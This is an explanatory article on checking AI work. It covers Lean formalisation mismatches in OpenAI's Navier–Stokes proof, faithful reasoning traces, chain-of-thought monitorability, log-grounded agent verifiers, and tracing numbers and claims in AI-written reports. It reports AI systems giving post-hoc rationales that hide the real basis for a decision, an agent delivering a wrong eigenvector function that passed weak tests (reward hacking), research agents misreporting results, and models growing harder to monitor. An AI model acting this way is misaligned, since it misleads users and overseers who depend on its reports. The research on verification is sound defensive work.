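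Bastounis and colleagues attribute these changes to how AI systems usually translate proofs. The system revises its code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the statement, whether or not the proof follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different one.

### Four derivatives or five

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations contains real examples. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to these equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time, with speeds growing without limit. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) drew attention to the formal Lean proof released with it. The argument therefore exists in two versions, a 166-page paper and the Lean proof. *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean* (Villatoro, 2026) reports that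 the Lean version has more than 423,500 lines of code in 817 files.

Bastounis and colleagues compared passages in the two. One lemma in the paper concerns N⁻¹, an operation that undoes a derivative taken in a particular direction. The lemma limits how large the result can be:

- in the paper, ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- in the Lean code, ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖F‖ᵣ is the largest size that the function F or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches, and Cₘ and Kₘ are constants that don't depend on F. To control the result and its first m derivatives, the paper needs m + 4 derivatives of F and the Lean code needs m + 5.

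The Lean limit is weaker. For example, suppose a ripple has a height of 10⁻¹² and is so fine that each derivative multiplies its height by 1,000. Its fourth derivative then reaches 1 and its fifth reaches 1,000. With m = 0, the paper's limit on the result is C₀, but the Lean limit is 1,000 × K₀.

The two versions differ in how they add up the waves of different frequencies that make up F. If m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the height of a wave of frequency k is at most about 1/kᵐ⁺⁴. Taking m derivatives multiplies this by kᵐ, and undoing the derivative can multiply it by another k, which leaves 1/k³. Because the problem is two-dimensional, the number of waves near frequency k grows in proportion to k, so together they contribute about 1/k², which has a finite sum over all k. The paper's short argument therefore seems to work. The Lean code uses a general result that leaves 1/k⁴ instead,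 which requires one more derivative.

This doesn't weaken the Lean theorem. The functions are smooth, so the extra derivative exists, and Lean has confirmed that the rest of the formal proof works with the weaker limit. But a mathematician who needs the sharper limit can't get it from the Lean code, so someone has to check the lemma in the paper.

Another mismatch, in the proof that two flows are the same, changes the argument more substantially. The paper bounds a term involving the flows' pressures by using one measure of how far the flows differ. The corresponding Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies, and the two bounds are hard to compare. The paper relies on a published theorem here, while the Lean code uses more elementary tools. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the paper's holds only at almost every moment.

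When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra Ultra about each passage, it described the mismatch in a little over three minutes. They also had to compare the passages by hand, which they call delicate and very time-consuming. They expect to find more mismatches, including in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, but they have not examined that proof in detail.

### What the mismatches do not show

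Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true. Amprazis (2026) went further in *OpenAI*, an article on a Greek technology site, reporting that the discrepancies called the proof's validity into question. That is a fair concern about the written argument, but not about the theorem.

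Villatoro has given the most detailed reply. He read the paper twice and found its ideas convincing but its explanation incomplete in several places, so the differences do not surprise him. He argues that people need to validate the Lean code instead of the paper. He also thinks that a conceptual error in any line of that code would invalidate the proof, so nobody yet knows whether it is correct.

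Readers don't have to look for conceptual errors in all 423,500 lines of code. Only a mistake in the final statement, or in a definition it depends on, could leave a valid proof of the wrong theorem. If an intermediate lemma differs from what its author intended, Lean uses the lemma as written and accepts the final theorem only if it still follows.

Someone who wants to understand the result still needs a sound written argument. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results that Lean has checked but compares this to accepting them on authority. He argues that mathematicians develop their intuition by trying to refute a claim and failing. A Lean certificate gives them no such practice. If the written argument is wrong, a reader who trusts it because of the certificate learns something false about why the theorem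 holds.

### Can a program guarantee a faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can take every mathematical text and either translate it faithfully or correctly report that it can't be translated.

Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two squares. The numbers 0, 1 and 2 are sums of two squares but 3 isn't, so n is 3. The textbook then defines r as 1/(n + 1), which is 1/4, and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. A translator can easily put this into Lean.

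If we change "two squares" to "two natural numbers", no such n exists, because every natural number is the sum of itself and 0. That leaves r undefined, so a faithful translator should refuse. But Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. If the translator uses that function, n becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean accepts the equation, because (1 + 1)² is 1 + 2 + 1.

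It is easy to see whether n exists in these two cases, but such a definition could define n as the smallest value for which some polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can determine for every such equation whether n exists. This problem is harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. No program can always solve the halting problem, and even a device that could would not be enough here. More complicated definitions can require a series of increasingly powerful devices.

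The theorem concerns a translator that must give the right answer for every possible text, so it doesn't rule out a program that translates most real papers faithfully and marks the rest "undecided". Human translators can't settle all of these equations either. A translator can also avoid the question by writing "if there is a smallest such n, then the equation holds", which states the doubtful assumption openly so the reader can judge it.

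The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof arose because the translation could stop once Lean accepted the proof. The theorem also doesn't explain them, because a reader can notice that one lemma has four extra derivatives and the other has five without solving an undecidable problem.

### Claim, artefact and verdict

Eigner and colleagues offer a general way to describe these problems. The claim is what the author says. The artefact is what the tool actually runs, and the verdict is what the tool reports. The same distinction applies outside mathematics:

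| Field | Claim | Artefact | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The theorem in the paper | The theorem in Lean | Proof accepted |
| Statistics | Group B scores higher than group A | A script that applies one test to one data file | p < 0.05 |
| Software | The function recognises leap years | Tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024 | All tests pass |

Even a reliable tool checks only the artefact, which may not match the written claim. Eigner and colleagues call an artefact statement-faithful if it establishes the claim with the same objects, conditions, conclusion and quantitative details, and if everything the claim refers to exists. It is argument-faithful if it also follows the author's reasoning. Statement-faithfulness is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the result is true, but checking whether the written derivation is right also requires argument-faithfulness.

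Their audit for fidelity starts from a fixed record of the claim in the author's own words. The auditor, who may be an AI system, sees only this record, the source and the finished artefacts, and not the reasoning of whoever built them. The auditor then works through nine steps:

1. Take the fixed record of the claim.
2. Extract the claims from the source again.
3. Work out which artefact checks each claim, and how.
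4. Run mechanical checks, for example for "sorry", extra axioms and default values such as the 0 for an empty set.
5. Translate each artefact literally back into ordinary language.
6. Change one condition, constant or piece of data at a time and run the check again.
7. Compare the list from step 3 with the one made when the tools first ran.
8. Record every mismatch and how serious it is.
9. Propose a verdict on each claim.

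Step 6 can expose a condition that has no effect. In Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, lowering the smallest exponent from 3 to 2 should make the check fail, because 3² + 4² = 5². If Lean still accepted the proof, the formal statement would not mean what it appears to mean. Step 5 gives weaker evidence, because the translation back into ordinary language can be unfaithful.

Each claim gets one of five labels: faithful, proof changed, statement changed, undecided or not proven. By these definitions, the trace example would count as "proof changed" and the lemma with five extra derivatives as "statement changed". When several labels apply, the claim gets the worst one. "Statement changed" is the worst of the five because a reader would mistake the result for an answer to the original question.

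A person has to settle some of the remaining cases. In Eigner and colleagues' small trial, the claim with two readings was that the maximum of xe⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679. The claim is therefore false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded, and only the author knows which they meant.

The trial did not include the audit, and Eigner and colleagues have not measured how often it finds mismatches or how much human time it takes. In their current version, the same AI system writes the artefacts for all the tools, translates them back and carries out the audit, so it could misread a claim the same way each time. They suggest repeating the audit on a sample with a different model or a human reviewer.

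This kind of audit also takes the claim as given, and a faithful proof can still address a less interesting question than the one people had in mind. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI's proof seems to qualify for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole.

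## Can a checker rely on the AI's own account of its steps?

An AI system's written reasoning can be sound even if the system reached its answer by other means, just as a Lean proof can be valid while taking a different route from the paper it accompanies.

Suppose a bank's AI system refuses a loan, writing that the applicant earns £18,000 and that the bank lends only to people who earn at least £20,000. An employee can confirm both facts, and the refusal follows from them. But the system may have based the decision on the applicant's postcode and written the argument afterwards.

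Each of these steps is valid, but the written reasoning as a whole, or trace, isn't faithful because it doesn't reflect the information the model relied on. The refusal is still right under the bank's rule, because valid steps from true facts support a conclusion wherever the steps came from, just as the factors of RSA-260 could be checked however they were found.

The employee has learned very little about the next case, though. The system might also refuse someone from the same postcode who earns £25,000, and give a different reason. Training on step labels doesn't remove this problem by itself, because it rewards valid steps whether or not the model used them.

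A trace can also be faithful and invalid. If the model in the drug-dose example really took three days to be 78 hours, step 1 is an accurate record of a mistake. The ward can't use the step, but a developer who wants to fix the model can.

Nwadike and colleagues suggest testing faithfulness by changing a step that should affect the answer. If someone changes the income in the bank's trace to £25,000, lets the model continue and still gets a refusal, the stated income probably wasn't the reason. They cite earlier experiments in which models often gave the same answer after researchers cut their reasoning short or added errors to it.

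The test can mislead, because a model that checks its steps against the application may correct the altered income. Resubmitting the loan application with a different postcode would be more informative, because it tests the system's behaviour directly and doesn't need a trace.

### When the reasoning isn't written down

A checker can test whether a model's reasoning trace is faithful only if the model writes one, and models increasingly solve problems without doing so. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's work on two abilities that make written reasoning less useful for oversight: solving problems without writing any steps, and controlling what the written steps reveal.

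OpenAI found that the first ability, reasoning without written steps, is stronger in models that have lower perplexity after their initial training, meaning they predict text better. Perplexity is 10 if a model gives each actual next word a probability of 1/10, and 5 if it gives each a probability of 1/5. OpenAI also found that some design changes strengthen this ability. Later reinforcement learning, or training on model-written text, can strengthen the second ability. Pachocki calls the two abilities imperfect measures but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

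In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity goes with better unwritten reasoning, and asks all the leading developers to publish how the two are related in their own models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

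Without a reasoning trace, a checker sees only what an agent did and what it reported, and mainly loses evidence about how the system works. A trace might show that the agent considered deleting a failing test, or that it guessed an answer and then looked for a justification.

Some kinds of checking also need a trace. In *interwhen*, Bhat, Chanda and colleagues have a model write its partial solutions in a fixed format so that a program can check them and correct the model while it is still working. They report accuracy 10 percentage points higher than with methods that only use more computation on each question. Such a program can't correct a model partway through if the model solves the problem before it writes anything.

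A checker can still ask for an argument after the fact and test whether it is valid. If an AI system produces a theorem with no visible reasoning, it can write a proof afterwards, and a Lean check of that proof is just as strong evidence as if the proof had come first. But the checker still needs the log to verify an agent's claims about what it did, because a plausible account written afterwards is no evidence that the events took place.

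### Claims tied to a log

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built a system that checks an agent's finished work without taking the agent's account on trust. In one of their test tasks, an agent must rank documents by their similarity to a query, using a particular version of a software package, and save the fifth-ranked document in a file. The system then works as follows:

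1. A program collects the task, the log of tool calls, the agent's final answer and the files it left behind.
2. The program turns each tool call in the log into a claim. It attaches a digest, which is a short fingerprint computed from the recorded call and its result, so that the claim rests on the log and not on the agent's summary.
3. A model adds the agent's other claims, such as that line 14 came fifth in the ranking, and notes which claims each one depends on. It does this before any check runs, so the results can't influence the list.
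4. A model writes the conditions that each claim must meet. For the final claim, that the delivered result is right, it sees only the task and a description of the starting files.
5. A critic attacks the conditions by looking for a case in which they all hold but the claim is false, or in which the claim is true but a condition fails.
6. For each condition, one model proposes a check, another runs it and a third reviews whether the outcome settles the matter.
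7. The program combines the outcomes into verdicts. No model can award a pass.

Hiding the agent's account in step 4 stops the agent from lowering the standard. An agent that has passed the tests it was given might describe passing them as its goal, and a model that read this description could adopt the same goal.

The critic in step 5 looks for gaps in coverage, such as the missing test for 2100 in the leap-year example. The model then has to fix the conditions. If a gap the critic found remains after four rounds, the claim stays unverified.

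The final result gets one of five verdicts, listed here from best to worst:

| Verdict | When the program gives it |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every condition holds, on conclusive evidence |
| Supported | Every condition holds, but some of the evidence is limited |
| Partial | Some conditions are impossible to check, and the rest hold |
| Unverified | A check failed to run properly, or the only evidence comes from the log |
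| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that an essential condition is false |

### Why a false step doesn't refute the result

Each intermediate claim gets the weakest verdict among its own and those of the claims it depends on, so one false claim weakens every claim that depends on it. This rule does not apply to the final result. Suppose an agent says that a customer list contained no duplicates, so it only had to sort the list. If the list did contain duplicates but the sorting command also removed them, the agent's reason is false but the delivered list is still right. The false claim removes one reason to trust the list, but checking the list directly can settle whether it meets the task.

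The system therefore ignores intermediate claims when it ranks several attempts at a task. Counting them could lower a correct result's rank because of a harmless slip in the agent's account. It could also reward an agent for padding the account with true but trivial claims, as FActScore can.

The system ranks attempts by the verdict on their final result, then by how few optional conditions they violate. Sun and colleagues describe the second criterion inconsistently. In an appendix, it is instead the share of the final result's conditions that the system verified. In a discussion of two failures, they refer to the share of the whole claim graph, which would make intermediate claims affect the ranking again.

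### Choosing among five attempts

Sun and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They had the system pick the best of five recorded attempts at each task. The choice mattered for only 36 tasks, because the five attempts at each of the others had all passed or all failed.

| Method | Tasks with a passing attempt ranked first, out of 36 |
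|---|---|
| Agent-as-a-Verifier, with gpt-5.6-luna | 30 |
| Scores from gpt-5.6-luna | 24 |
| Scores from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | About 28 |

The scoring method compares transcripts without inspecting the files. With gpt-5.6-luna, 139 of its 180 scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55, so tiny differences often decided the ranking. Comparing the two methods using the same model is the fairest test of the checking procedure, but its lead over the better scorer is only about two tasks.

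The way successes were counted may also favour Agent-as-a-Verifier. When several attempts tied for first place, the task counted as a success if any of them had passed. Agent-as-a-Verifier has only five possible verdicts, so it is likely to produce more ties than a method with fine-grained scores. It is also much slower, taking tens of minutes to check an attempt that itself took about three.

Because intermediate claims don't enter the ranking, the 30 successes provide little evidence about whether checking an agent's steps is useful. They mostly support splitting the task into conditions and testing the delivered files against each one. Sun and colleagues have not yet tested how much each part of the system contributes.

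A second experiment gave intermediate claims a larger role. An agent submitted its claims while it was working, and the system sent back any refutation with a counterexample. The same agent solved more tasks with this help than without it:

| Tasks | Agent alone | Agent with the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 12 public problems | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 87 tasks | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym, 50 software-security tasks | 37 | 45 |

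On one FrontierMath problem, the agent's first answer differed from the right one by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for ordinary numerical calculation to detect. The verifier used algebra to show that the answer was wrong, and the agent corrected it. But the work took roughly ten times as long with the verifier, and on two of the three sets the verifier made the agent continue if it tried to stop without an accepted answer. The extra time and attempts may account for some of the improvement.

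### A wrong solution that passed the tests

The verifier also found problems in solutions that had wrongly passed the benchmark's own tests. In one case that Sun and colleagues describe, the task was to write a fast function that finds the largest eigenvalue of a matrix and its eigenvector. An eigenvector of a matrix A is a list of numbers v that A only rescales, so A × v = λ × v, where the number λ is the eigenvalue.

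For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the agent's function returned the eigenvector (b, λ − a). This is correct in exact arithmetic, but a computer keeps only about 16 digits. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one with rows of roughly (−5.4 × 10²³, −5.4 × 10²³) and (−0.53, 0.93). Here λ differs from a by about 0.5, but at that size the numbers a computer can store are tens of millions apart. The computed λ − a is therefore 0, and after rescaling the eigenvector becomes (−1, 0). The second entry of A × v is then 0.53, which should equal the second entry of λ × v but that entry is 0.

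Anyone can confirm the error by running the function on this matrix. The benchmark missed it because both of its correctness tests used the same single random matrix of each size. A speed test generated 100 more matrices of each size but did not check the answers. The agent's log also contains a late stress test that failed on a matrix with two rows, but the agent delivered the function unchanged.

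Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. The log shows that a warning was available, but not that the agent ignored it on purpose. The case also shows a weakness in the 36-task comparison, because the benchmark had marked this solution as passing and a verifier that rightly rejects it risks losing credit.

### What still depends on a model's judgement

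Models still extract the claims, interpret the task, choose the checks and review the evidence. Turning a task into conditions may change its meaning, as can happen when a theorem is translated into Lean. In the main experiment, the same model played all six roles, so it could repeat the same misreading of the task in several of them. The limits on which tools each role could use were also partly just instructions to the model.

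Six tasks went wrong, in three ways:

- In two, the system verified a failing attempt because it had compared the result with files that the agent itself had produced.
- In two, it rejected the only passing attempt because it read the task too literally. One program imported a standard module called sys, which the task hadn't listed.
- In two, it couldn't run the decisive check. One of these needed an image model that the test environment couldn't run.

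In the document-ranking task, the verdict depended on the choice of model. One agent had saved the wrong document. With gpt-5.6-luna, the system verified the document by comparing it with the ranking in the agent's own log, which contained the same mistake. With the stronger gpt-5.6-terra in every role, the conditions covered only what the log recorded and what the file contained, so the system avoided the false acceptance and returned a verdict of "partial". But with gpt-5.6-terra, the system verified a database repair by comparing it with the agent's own repaired database, and it made the same mistake about sys as it had with the weaker model.

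### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Logs and result files can help with written reports too, but finding a number in them isn't enough. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers that nine AI research agents had written about 15 open scientific problems. An AI judge had found that only 21 of the 135 papers met its standards of research integrity. Most failures were mismatches between the paper and the work, such as a claim of 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320.

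The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, and 211 were real claims about results. They could trace 158 of the claims to the right result in the agent's files. Of the other 53, only six had no source there at all. The remaining 47 numbers did appear in the files, but as something else:

| What the paper reported | What the number was |
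|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| A score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The score of the method it was meant to beat |
| An average over three runs | The result of one run |
| A multiplier of 1.57 | A time of 1.57 seconds |

A search for the number anywhere in the files would have accepted 208 of the 211 claims, including 50 of the 53 that nobody could trace. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a deterministic checker, a program that uses no AI model and always gives the same verdict on the same input. It compares the words around a number in the paper with the label on each matching value in the files:

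score = shared words / (√(words in either) × √(words around the claim)).

If nine words surround the claim and three of the label's four words are among them, there are ten different words in all and the score is 3/(√10 × √9), or about 0.32. The checker requires a score of at least 0.12. It also repeats the search with up to ten slightly different numbers, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751 for 0.8749. If any of them scores as well as the real number, the match could be a coincidence, so the checker doesn't certify the claim.

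The researchers compared the checker with an AI judge, Claude Opus 5.5, which had the same evidence as the human labellers. Of the 211 claims, 53 were untraceable. The checker accepted seven of these, and the judge accepted 19. The checker also accepted fewer of the traceable claims, 49% compared with the judge's 95%.

The judge and the checker work well together. Of the 129 claims that the researchers had not used to tune any method, both accepted the same 52, and 51 of these were traceable. The judge accepted 11 of the 35 untraceable claims in this set, and the checker accepted six. If their errors were independent, both would have accepted about two of the same untraceable claims, and they shared one. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a judge and a simple program share fewer mistakes than two AI models usually do.

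The drawback is that this agreement leaves out 43 of the 94 traceable claims in that set. A claim without a certificate isn't necessarily false. Of the 126 claims the checker declined to certify in the full set, 80 were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend sending such claims to a person, who can use the AI judge's verdict to decide which ones need the most attention.

Checking a few prominent numbers may give the wrong impression of the rest. For each paper, the benchmark's judge ran only two or three tests of whether numbers could be traced, and it gave high ratings to papers by the agent Opus 5.5. Yet the checker certified only 14% of that agent's numbers, compared with 63% for an agent with a similar rating. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 reports its main results correctly but is less careful elsewhere, though they would need more hand-labelled claims to confirm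 this.

Certification shows only that a number in the paper matches the result files. The experiment behind it may still be badly designed. An agent could avoid most mismatches by having a program copy each value from the files into the paper instead of retyping it.

### Finding the stage where an error entered

Some AI workflows pass text through many stages, and a false claim in the final output could have entered at any of them. To summarise a long book, for example, a model may summarise each passage, then combine those summaries into longer ones until one remains.

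Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, trace such claims backwards. Their method needs a saved copy of every intermediate text and a record of which texts went into which. It extracts claims from the final output with Claimify and treats each one as follows:

1. It takes the texts that went directly into the final output and has a model select the sentences that clearly support or contradict the claim.
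2. A model decides whether the claim is fully supported, not fully supported or inconclusive.
3. If the claim is supported or inconclusive, the method moves back to the texts behind the ones that supplied evidence. If it isn't supported, the method moves back to the texts behind all those it has just checked, in case the model overlooked something.
4. It repeats this until it has reached the original source or has found the claim unsupported a set number of times in a row.

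The model selects sentences by number, and a program looks them up, so the model can't invent a quotation. Checking several texts together also matters, because a single text may support only part of a claim. One intermediate summary might mention a company's first purchase of 2020, another its second, and a third its plan to expand into healthcare. A checker needs all three to support the claim that the company bought two firms that year as part of this plan.

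Suppose a novel mentions a fire and later describes Anna leaving the city. A chapter summary says that she left because of the fire, and the final summary repeats this. VeriTrail finds that the chapter summary supports the claim but the novel doesn't, so the model probably introduced the error when it wrote the chapter summary. If the chapter summary hadn't supported the claim either, VeriTrail would attribute the error to the final step.

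Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers based on 1,479 news articles. A simpler method retrieves the 15 source passages most similar to each claim and has a model judge the claim from those passages. The table also includes Gemini 1.5 Pro, which read the whole source at once.

| Method | Books: unsupported claims caught | Books: alarms that were right | News: unsupported claims caught | News: alarms that were right |
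|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stopping at the first unsupported verdict | 86.5% | 44.1% | 89.8% | 55.1% |
| VeriTrail, stopping after three in a row | 70.8% | 75.6% | 55.9% | 84.5% |
| Retrieved passages | 69.8% | 39.6% | 57.5% | 66.4% |
| Whole source at once | 31.2% | 33.7% | 70.1% | 29.4% |

Stopping at the first "unsupported" verdict catches the most errors, but more than half of its alarms on claims about the books are false. Waiting for three such verdicts in a row gives the model more chances to find evidence it missed, which removes most of the false alarms but lets through 44% of the unsupported claims about the news. The models tested here date from 2024 and early 2025, and a newer model might do much better when it reads the whole source.

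These scores measure how well VeriTrail detects unsupported claims, not how often it identifies the right stage. The human labels cover only whether the final claims agree with the source. A wrong verdict on an intermediate text can lead VeriTrail to attribute an error to the wrong stage, and it can't identify a stage at all when the verdicts are a mixture of inconclusive and unsupported.

VeriTrail doesn't need a faithful trace, because a program records which texts went into each stage. But that record can't show which of those texts the model used, or what else it relied on. If a future model summarises the whole book in one step, VeriTrail can still compare the summary with the book, but it will have no intermediate stages to search.
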